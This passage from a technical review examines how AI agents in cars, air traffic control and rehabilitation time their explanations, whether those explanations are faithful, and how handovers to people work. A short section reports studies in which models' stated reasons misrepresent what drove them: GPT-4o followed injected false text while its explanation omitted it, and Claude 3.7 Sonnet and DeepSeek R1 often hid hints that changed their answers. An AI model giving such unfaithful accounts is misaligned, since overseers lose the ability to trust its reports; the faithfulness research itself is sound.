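Salience is how noticeable new information would be, and effort is how much physical work it takes to perceive it. Expectancy reflects how soon the person expects something new, and value is how much they would gain from it. In the example, only expectancy changes. It grows over time, so the passenger becomes increasingly likely to search for a reason.

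Every second, the car chooses whether to explain or wait. The model assigns a workload of 0.3 to hearing an explanation and 0.1 to each second after it. Each second of waiting adds 0.4 if the passenger searches for the reason and 0.2 otherwise. The situation may also resolve itself, so that no explanation is needed. A program works backwards from the event to find the choices with the lowest expected workload, much as the designers of ACAS X filled their table.

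For events between 5 and 15 seconds away, the program recommended giving an explanation three seconds beforehand. For events 16 seconds or more away, it recommended two explanations, one after two seconds and another three seconds before the event. Bairy and Fränzle call the workload values educated guesses, so the three-second figure is only as reliable as those guesses.

The calculation took less than a second for events up to 20 seconds away, but the time grew exponentially for longer periods. A full second would use a third of the three-second window, so a developer would do better to calculate the moments in advance and store them.

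In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) tested the result with 17 people in a computer game. When a colour name appeared on the screen, players had to collect coins of that colour. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to respond, which the team regards as confirming the three-second window.

That conclusion goes too far. The game did not compare different lead times, so it can't show that three seconds is better than two or five. With an average of 2.58 seconds, some responses could also have taken longer than three. The cue was a single word telling people what to do, which is simpler than a reason. One of the messages that Du and colleagues used, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down", takes 2.4 seconds to say. If the car began speaking three seconds before acting, the passenger would have about half a second left to think. The seven seconds in their experiment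 seem safer for a sentence, but the experiment didn't test a shorter interval either.

The choice is harder still in a car with several passengers, since one may be asleep while another watches the road. Bairy (2025), in *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles*, extends the approach to such groups and to explanations given in several steps. *What to tell when?* (2023) addresses the content of explanations as well as their timing, and models the exchange between system and user as a game over a longer period.

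### Advice under time pressure

In driving, the person often only has to understand what the car is doing. When the person has to accept or reject the agent's advice, an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

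One remedy for over-reliance is to delay the AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some participants decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

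Such delays are acceptable when someone is planning a meal, as in that experiment, but not when a controller has 25 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied people solving logic puzzles with and without time pressure, and varied whether the AI's advice came immediately or only after the person's first answer. Time pressure changed which arrangement was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the advice differently from those who did not. Logic puzzles are very different from air traffic control, but the result is a reason not to choose the timing of explanations based on tests without time pressure.

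Defenders of explanations answer that most of these experiments used explanations that were hard to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the advice without looking closely.

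The timing of an explanation may also matter. Bairy and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that compared giving people explanations before an AI's decision, after it, both times or not at all. Explanations beforehand helped people anticipate bias, and explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened. People who received both judged more accurately how far to trust the system.

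For a developer with a hard deadline, the maze studies suggest testing whether people can check an explanation in the time they have. A controller can check "these two aircraft will pass four miles apart" by looking at two predicted tracks. A list of 20 weighted factors behind the same instruction might be more complete, but nobody could check it in 25 seconds.

### Why controllers accept advice

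Air traffic controllers may accept a computer's advice because they understand it, or because it is what they would have done. Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested the second possibility in 2014 with 16 controllers. They recorded how each controller resolved a set of conflicts, and later showed them solutions to similar conflicts, presented as a computer's advice. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions in disguise, and others were a colleague's different but workable solutions. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

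MAHALO, a European research project (2020–2022), compared this effect with that of explanation. It trained a machine-learning system to propose solutions to conflicts and tested the advice with controllers from Italy and Sweden. The advice matched the individual controller's style, matched the group's average style, or followed a calculated optimum. The display ranged from the bare instruction to a diagram of the safe and unsafe manoeuvres with a text explanation. Neither a closer match nor a fuller explanation consistently increased acceptance, and controllers' preferences differed.

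A related European project, TAPAS, looked at how the need for explanation changes with the time available. It covered traffic flow planning, which happens well ahead of the flights, and resolving conflicts between aircraft already in the air. Planners had time to explore why the system proposed a delay for a particular flight. Controllers resolving conflicts had little time to read, so explanations were more useful to them in training and in reviews after a shift. This fits EASA's idea that people should learn beforehand how a system behaves.

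However, high acceptance shouldn't be the developer's main goal. A system that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, and the controller is then unlikely to notice. Advice that matches the controller's habits does help under time pressure, because the controller can compare it with their own plan almost at once. A developer could offer the familiar solution when it is about as safe as the others, and use the limited time for explanation on advice that differs from what the controller expects. Tests should include wrong advice in the controller's own style, to see how often people catch it.

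### Feedback during and after a movement

In rehabilitation, the patient has to learn a movement well enough to do it without the device, and constant feedback can get in the way. In experiments that Schmidt and Wulf published in 1997, people practised a pattern of lever movements. Those who saw their movement on a screen while making it performed better during practice but worse than the others once the screen was off. Vander Linden and colleagues had found something similar in 1993 for people learning to push with a set force. Those who got feedback during the push made the smallest errors in practice and the largest without it two days later.

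The usual explanation is that learners come to depend on the feedback and pay less attention to how the movement feels. Giving feedback less often can help. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) told one group their result after every attempt. They told another group after about half of the attempts, and less often as practice went on. The second group remembered the movement better the next day.

Swinnen and colleagues found in 1990 that people learned less when they received their result immediately after a movement than when it came a few seconds later, perhaps because the delay let them judge the movement for themselves. A rehabilitation agent that takes two seconds to prepare its comment on a repetition may therefore do no harm, and might even help. The comment only has to arrive before the next repetition starts, so faster software would not help.

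These experiments mostly used simple movements and healthy people. For a complex skill, frequent feedback can be better. In a 1998 study by Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, people learning to move on a ski simulator did best afterwards if they had received feedback on every practice trial. Patients may also respond differently from healthy people. Winstein, Merians and Sullivan found in 1999 that the amount of feedback made little difference to how well people learned an arm movement after a stroke. A developer can't assume that less feedback suits every patient and should test how well each patient moves without it, ideally a day or more after the session.

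A coaching agent can begin with constant feedback and gradually withdraw it. Crowell and Davis (2011) did this over eight sessions with ten runners whose feet hit the ground unusually hard. The runners saw the shock to their shins on a screen while they ran on a treadmill. The peak shock fell by about half and was still lower a month later. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether withdrawing the feedback worked better than keeping it.

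Cues that prevent injury need separate treatment. The tone that warns a patient not to bend a healing knee too far must sound every time they approach the limit, even if they come to depend on it. The agent can leave out comments on style and wait until the knee is at rest to explain the tone.

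## Producing explanations in time and checking that they are true

An air traffic controller with 25 seconds to judge an agent's instruction needs the agent's real reason for it quickly. How hard that reason is to provide depends mostly on how the agent decides. An agent that follows explicit rules already has a reason when it acts. A neural network has only a long series of calculations, so the developer has to extract a reason from them or train the network to write one.

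### Four ways to produce a reason

Belief-desire-intention agents typically keep a log of their beliefs, goals and actions, so the reason for an action can be looked up. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program can pick entries from this log when someone asks for an explanation. For example, a rehabilitation device that has shortened an exercise might find the belief "resistance has risen" and the goal "protect the joint". The lookup takes almost no time, but the program has to pick entries that are useful to the person asking. The device probably also believed that its battery was charged, which was necessary for the plan but wouldn't help the patient understand why the exercise was shortened.

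A developer can also prepare explanations in advance, as Schwammberger and Klös propose to do with a timed automaton that models a car's behaviour. They attach short phrases to the branches that the recipient needs and remove the rest, partly because a large model could take too long to search. On the road, the car only has to find which condition held and fill in the phrase. This works only if the automaton describes the car's behaviour completely and correctly. If a learned planner drives the car, the phrases may describe a different program from the one in control.

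Attribution methods estimate how much each input affected a network's output. The fastest ones calculate a gradient, which is how quickly the output would change if an input changed slightly. This takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network. Others alter one input at a time and rerun the network after each change. SHAP, a popular method, averages an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. An exact calculation covers 64 combinations for six inputs and more than a million for 20, so developers usually estimate the average from a sample.

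A language model can also write its reasons in words. It can do this in situations nobody prepared for, but the writing takes time.

| Method | Extra work while the agent runs | Main threat to faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's own record | Looking up entries and choosing a few | The choice may leave out the decisive entry |
| Filling a prepared template | Finding the condition that held and inserting its phrase | The template may not match the program that acts |
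| Calculating which inputs mattered | A few extra runs of the network, or thousands | A highlighted input may not affect the action |
| Writing reasons in words | One step per token, often tenths of a second in total | The text may have little influence on the action |

### A conflict resolved by Agent Mallard

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a rules-based agent for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes. The fixed routes greatly reduce the number of choices. In ordinary airspace, with headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 flight levels, one aircraft has 1,440 combinations of heading and level, and a pair has about two million. On Mallard's routes, an aircraft can fly along the centre line or in a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, which leaves 60 combinations of lane and level for one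 aircraft and 3,600 for a pair.

The lanes also guarantee some of the separation in advance. The two outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, and each aircraft's navigation keeps it within 1 mile of its lane, so aircraft in opposite lanes stay at least 5 miles apart.

Take the earlier example of two aircraft 60 nautical miles apart, flying straight towards each other at the same height. If both were on the centre line of one route, Mallard would work like this:

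1. It simulates the whole sector for the next hour, with variations such as different winds and slow pilot responses. It finds that the two aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other in 3 minutes 40 seconds.
2. It traces the conflict to the instructions that currently keep both aircraft on the centre line at that height. It leaves the rest of their plans alone.
3. It assigns the conflict to one of 36 types, according to whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle at which they meet and their relative speeds. This one is head-on, level and at similar speeds.
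4. It takes the first strategy from a ranked list for that type, which reflects controllers' expertise. Each aircraft moves to the lane on its own left, which puts them on opposite sides of the centre line.
5. It simulates the sector again. Suppose the lane change brings one of them into conflict with a third aircraft, and no further change solves that. Mallard then undoes the lane change and tries the next strategy, a descent by one of the two.
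6. The descent passes the simulation, so Mallard accepts it without testing the rest of the list.

Mallard can now show the controller that one aircraft should descend because of head-on traffic at the same level, and that Mallard rejected a lane change because of a third aircraft. Each part of this explanation comes from a step that led to the instruction. Mallard could not truthfully add that descending was the best option, because it stopped at the first safe plan and never tested a climb. An explanation can also be faithful to these steps but wrong about the traffic, for instance if the simulation predicted the third aircraft's path badly.

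Mallard also shortens its search for a plan by abandoning any sequence that has not worked after three changes. With five strategies for each conflict, it would need at most 156 simulations of the sector. For the whole search to finish within five seconds, each simulation would have to take at most about 32 milliseconds, but Kent and colleagues have not yet reported running times. If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

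Kent and colleagues propose a sparse display for live work, showing planned paths, upcoming instructions and alerts. Controllers could use a second, more detailed display in training or after a shift to replay how Mallard classified each conflict and what it tried. UK controllers who walked through examples found the reasoning broadly familiar, but the team hasn't yet evaluated the displays with controllers.

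### A learned agent for the same task

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on similar tasks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards (*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*). In collision-avoidance tasks, the network receives numbers such as the other aircraft's direction and distance. It chooses from only five actions because it makes small adjustments. A separate program combines adjustments made in quick succession into one normal instruction, so three 10-degree left turns become "turn left 30 degrees". In route-following tests, this worked about as well as training a network with 37 actions.

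The method makes the agent's instructions more natural but harder to explain. The network never compared a 30-degree turn with one of 20 or 40 degrees. A faithful account of the angle would have to explain why the network chose each small turn and why it then stopped.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical trial with live traffic, lists methods a developer could try with such an agent. Splitting the reward into parts, such as keeping aircraft separated and staying on route, shows what the agent learned to value in general but doesn't explain a particular turn. The agent also estimates the reward it expects from the current situation. A sudden drop in this estimate might warn the controller, though it doesn't necessarily mean the agent will fail.

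Changing the inputs is probably the most informative method for the head-on pair. The developer can move the second aircraft far away in the data and run the network again. If the network no longer turns the first aircraft, the second one mattered. The network in the case study has only about 8,000 parameters, so even 100 runs would be quick. The controller could then see which aircraft caused the turn, but would still not know why the agent chose left rather than right, or whether it had evaluated a descent. Mallard's record of the strategies it tried would show some of this without extra runs.

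### Testing whether a reason is true

Suppose a coaching agent interrupts a training plan and tells the user to call an ambulance "because you mentioned chest pain". To test this reason, the developer can replay the conversation without the mention of chest pain. If the warning still appears, something else was enough to trigger it. The developer can also restore the mention and change something the agent did not cite, such as the user's age. If the warning disappears when the user is younger, age affected the decision and the agent's explanation was incomplete.

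Removing a cause to see whether the decision changes gives a result that is harder to interpret when two causes would each have been enough. If a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, removing only the pedestrian may change nothing, although the pedestrian was also a reason to stop. The developer therefore has to remove each cause alone and then both together. With three possible causes, there are eight combinations to test. If the agent's decisions involve chance, each combination also needs several runs, or the same random numbers every time. Most of this testing has to happen before approval or after an incident, because the agent rarely has time for it while acting.

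Attribution methods have often done badly when researchers tested them by altering the network or its input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained values in image-recognition networks with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture, though the simple gradient method passed the test. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that various methods rated most important and retrained the networks. For several popular methods, accuracy fell no more than when the researchers deleted pixels at random.

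In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of the screen that influence a game-playing agent's decisions. Earlier researchers had seen highlights around a tunnel through the wall of bricks in Breakout and concluded that the agent was aiming for it. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel and found that the highlights did not reliably move with it. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

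In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone and used gradients to rate the importance of its six inputs. The zone's coordinates received the highest ratings as the aircraft passed the zone. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was concentrating on safety.

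But the zone stayed in the middle of the map throughout, so the agent could have learned a fixed detour around the middle without learning to avoid the zone. Moving the zone and checking whether the aircraft steered around its new position would show which it had learned, but the paper reports no such test.

### Do driving models do what they write?

When the reason is written, the developer can also edit the text and leave the scene unchanged. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed one model's text from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

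Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to the meaning of its text, but changing its stated decision moved its path at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether normal text was present than to what it meant. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an effect of about 16% on average, compared with about 3% for changing its meaning. Rewriting ORION's stated decision moved its path no more than a harmless rewording did.

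The most effective edit to Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the end of its path by only about 2 metres more than a rewording did, averaged over all the scenes. Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and reversing a nudge should move a path by only a metre or so. But some edits changed decisions about speed, and a car that stops instead of continuing at 50 km/h ends up tens of metres short after six seconds.

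Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' original reasons matched their paths when the text mentioned moving left or right:

| Model | Scenes in which the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM data | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV data | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV data | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV data | 59 of 121 |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The test may underrate them somewhat, because a car that nudges left around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, so a passenger would find it convincing and could usually predict the car's movement from it. But changing the meaning of the text had little effect, which suggests that the text accompanies the decision more than it causes it.

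The researchers then erased the object that each reason named, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but its planned path stayed almost the same.

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 study, gave GPT-4o false information in the text that came with a driving scene. The path the model planned followed the false information. Its explanation did not mention that information and still described the scene correctly, so someone checking the explanation against the road would have found nothing wrong.

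General language models also often leave out of their explanations what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

### Training models to give consistent reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that truthfully reflects the decision. They compared Alpamayo in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, it often planned better paths even when its written reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

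A model called Pinocchio checks five links in an explanation: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, whether the path fits the decision, and whether the path fits the justification. A planner trained only to predict accurate paths passed all five checks in 43% of scenes from Germany. A planner also trained with rewards from Pinocchio passed in 61%, but its average path error was 4.32 metres, up from 4.17. Google's Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also judged the results, so the planner may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 87–95% of the cases they checked.

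Foutter and colleagues also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reason and its path 7.6% of the time, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both results are poor, and the difference, about five scenes against three, could easily be chance. Consistency also doesn't prove that a reason is faithful because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model can produce perfectly consistent text while its path comes from another part of the network.

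### What waiting for the reason costs

The driving tests in *TacitVLA* show what a car gains by waiting for its written reasons. They compare three versions of one model in simulation:

| Version | Time until the action was ready | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasons | 127 ms | 46.4% |
| Trained with reasons, waits for the text | 269 ms | 52.3% |
| Trained with reasons, does not wait | 127 ms | 52.5% |

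Learning from written reasons improved the driving, but waiting for the text did not improve the score further. Waiting took an extra 142 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. The version that waited caused at-fault collisions in slightly fewer scenes, 5.5% against 6.7%, so the text may have helped a little in ways that the overall score doesn't show.

Writing out the reasoning makes planning worse in some situations. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites such results for AutoVLA and another driving model, AdaThinkDrive. It also cites evidence that generated text can draw a model's attention away from the images.

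Li and colleagues used FlashDrive to cut the time Alpamayo 1.5 takes to write its reasons by almost four-fifths, to 58 milliseconds. Drafting several tokens at once works well in driving because the reasons are short and follow a regular pattern.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, favours thinking at length only when the situation requires it, because most driving is routine. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise the rare exceptions, and that check would also take time.

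If a car acts without waiting for its reasoning to update, its explanation can be out of date. *AutoMoT* updates its reasoning less often than its actions, so a car could already be braking for a cyclist while its latest text still describes an empty road. Such a system should at least show which moment each explanation refers to.

### Shortening an explanation

An agent that is running out of time should give the most useful part of its explanation first. In the air traffic example, a controller has to know the action to be able to do anything. The main cause shows where to look on the screen, and the rejected alternatives save the controller from considering them again. At 2.5 words a second, Mallard's explanation could look like this:

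| Part | Example | Time to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Descend the eastbound aircraft now." | 2.0 s |
| Main cause | "Head-on traffic at the same level." | 2.4 s |
| Alternative rejected | "A lane change would meet a third aircraft." | 3.2 s |
| Full record | Traffic data, simulations and every strategy tried | Kept for later |

The three sentences take 7.6 seconds in total, which leaves the controller about 17 of the 25 seconds to check the instruction and decide. With only five seconds for the explanation, the agent would stop after the main cause.

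The agent also has to compute each part of the explanation in time, within the share of the processor that the developer reserved for explanations. It can have the first sentence ready as soon as it has chosen the action, and prepare the next while the controller is listening. It should save the full record when it makes the decision. If it tried to reconstruct its reasons an hour later, newer data might have replaced the positions and forecasts it used.

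A shortened explanation can mislead even if it is true. When an agent gives one cause, people may assume it was the only one. Suppose a rehabilitation device stops both because the patient's knee is stiff and because a loose strap has made the sensor unreliable. If it says only "Your knee is stiff", the patient may rest and start again without tightening the strap. "Knee stiff, check strap" takes less than two seconds to say and prevents this mistake.

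Leaving a condition out of an explanation can also make a correct agent look wrong. Mallard rejects plans that would become unsafe if aircraft lost radio contact for 15 minutes. A controller who hears that a lane change would conflict with a third aircraft, but sees no conflict on the screen, may decide that the agent is wrong. The agent could state the condition by adding "if radio fails", which would take about a second to say.

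An explanation that leaves out the alternatives can suggest that the agent compared them all and chose the best. A controller might then rule out a climb that Mallard never tested. The display could mark each alternative "rejected" or "not tested", which takes little space.

Developers should therefore test the short version separately, first by removing the cause it names and checking whether the action changes. They should also ask recipients what they think would happen without that cause. In the rehabilitation example, a patient who hears only about the stiff knee would probably expect the device to work normally once the knee relaxes, but the loose strap would stop it again.

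## Handing a decision to a person in time

Even with a good explanation, a handover works only if the person can notice the request, understand the situation, decide and act before the deadline, and if the agent can keep things safe until then. A developer can add up the longest reasonable time for each of the four steps. If the total exceeds the time available, a person can't be the fallback.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 96 metres, and the car covers the other 104 metres in 3.7 seconds, so braking must start within that time. Someone reading in the driver's seat might need 0.5 seconds to notice an alarm, 2 to look up and understand, 1 to decide and 0.7 to reach the pedal. The total of 4.2 seconds is too long, so the car has to brake by itself. If it detected the blockage at 300 metres, braking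 could start up to 7.3 seconds later, which is enough time for this driver but might not be for a slower one.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request to take over, or from the critical event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

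Some of the differences come from the situation and the driver's activity:

| Comparison within the same study | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| A large time budget instead of a small one | 1.35 s longer |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
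| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the effect of practice matters for interpreting all the other figures. A car owner who has not had a takeover request in months is closer to a participant on the first attempt.

The spread of takeover times matters more than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one of the listed experiments, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for human reaction times, about one driver in 80 would need more than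 ten seconds and one in 1,000 more than 14. That experiment wasn't urgent, so some of these drivers would hurry in an emergency.

The published averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their data can't show which time budget is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers on real roads, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but those were test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

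After taking the wheel, a driver also needs time to regain full control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites several studies in which reaction time alone was a poor guide to how well people then drove. A driver can respond quickly but swerve violently, for example. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget for a handover as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they compared recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, with an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

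They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the traffic, partly because a very early request can seem like a false alarm. But the budget can't be longer than the warning the sensors provide. If the car predicts that its driver needs 12 seconds and its sensors can give only eight seconds' warning, it has to slow down in advance, restrict what the driver may do, or plan to handle the hazard without the driver.

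### The ten-second period

The best-known time limit for a handover is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds and switch off films and other entertainment on the car's own screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, which normally means braking gently to a stop.

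At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system must keep driving throughout, and must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, which is at least 524 metres away at this speed.

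So the car, not the driver, is the fallback for most hazards on the road. The exception is a severe failure, when the car may begin stopping immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that the car can then no longer meet all the requirements.

The system must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. In the slowest case under these rules, a driver who collapses just after a check could be unresponsive for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 during it, 10 during the demand and 9 while the car brakes. A car travelling at 130 km/h when the driver collapses would cover more than two kilometres in that time.

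R185, the UN regulation of 2026, separates driving features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. Both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operating domain, according to a note from the standards body SAE summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The fallback user must be ready to take over, and the car judges this partly from where they look. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance divides the relevant area into zones, including the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instruments. The car must also continuously show the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour.

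GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they have approval under R185. R185 sets no handover period, so a manufacturer that took this route would have to justify its own. The British standards body BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) suggests a starting point by defining a fallback user as someone who must be able to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". A car that lets its user watch films should therefore allow more time than one that permits only music.

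### Remote help during a power cut

Robotaxis have no driver on board, so their operators rely on remote staff. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer queries the car sends when its software has low confidence about a situation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An answer takes seconds at best, so remote staff can't prevent a collision that is one second away. They can help a car that has stopped safely and can wait for an answer.

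On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

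Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the staff can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every 40 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car sends a request after every eight minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 40 a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for eight of those minutes and stands still for the other 12, which means about 480 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

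Doubling the staff would reduce the wait to two minutes, but 160 cars would still be stranded at any moment. Halving the requests would also leave 160 cars stranded. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that the company announced an update that would let its cars cross disabled signals "more decisively". The cars now have to make more of these decisions alone, so Waymo has to show that the confirmation checks were not preventing accidents.

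Another remedy is for a person to make one decision for many cars. If ten are waiting at the same dark traffic signal, a single decision about the junction could release them all in order. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, and that a system that treats every vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the driving software. That seems right, and it means testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the event shows the need to regulate remote operation. The UN rules don't yet do so, because the negotiators left remote assistance for later.

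More staff would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. The developer therefore has to decide what a car does when nobody answers. A car at a junction might wait 20 seconds, then pull over at the nearest clear kerb. The operator could also withdraw cars from service before the queue grows.

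### When two instructions conflict

A person and an automatic system may also give opposite instructions, as they did before the Überlingen collision, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. According to the German investigation, the controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend about 43 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instruction, then repeated his own.

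The controller was working alone at two screens, and technicians had taken the main telephone lines and part of the conflict alert out of service. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the report. The manuals were also unclear about whether crews should obey TCAS or the controller. In Japan 17 months earlier, one crew had also obeyed a controller instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were injured when the two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

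In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it an explicit rule that pilots follow the TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and tell the controller they are doing so. The controller then stops giving that aircraft instructions that affect its path until the crew report that the conflict is over. The rule gives authority to the system with the most recent information, since TCAS updates every second, whereas a radar picture can be several seconds old. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft, which a voice instruction to one crew can't do.

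An air traffic control agent would have to follow the same rule. It could keep separating the surrounding traffic but would have to stop instructing the aircraft with the advisory. It would also have to learn about the advisory quickly. A direct data link would be safer than relying on a pilot's radio call, because the agent might issue a conflicting instruction before the pilot reports the advisory.

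The United Nations regulation on lane keeping has a similar rule for cars. A car in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre may delay handing over control until the risk of collision has passed. Otherwise, a startled driver who grabbed the wheel could cancel the braking.

A fixed order of authority suits conflicts that last seconds, but in longer ones either the person or the agent may be wrong. Rushby contrasts two flights. On Air India flight 855 in 1978, the captain trusted a faulty instrument and flew into the sea, although other instruments were right. On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, an engine exploded and the crew rightly declined some of the actions the aircraft's computer listed. Rushby concludes that an agent must work out what the person believes, so that it can address a mistaken belief directly, but must also be able to take advice.

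### From a device to a therapist

Health alerts often fail because nobody reads them in time. Suppose a home rehabilitation device finds at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a patient's repaired knee has become stiffer, and the patient reports a swollen, painful calf. The message reaches the therapist's screen within a minute, but the therapist doesn't open it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The stiffness could wait that long, but the calf needed prompt attention because swelling and pain there can be signs of a blood clot, which may travel to the lungs.

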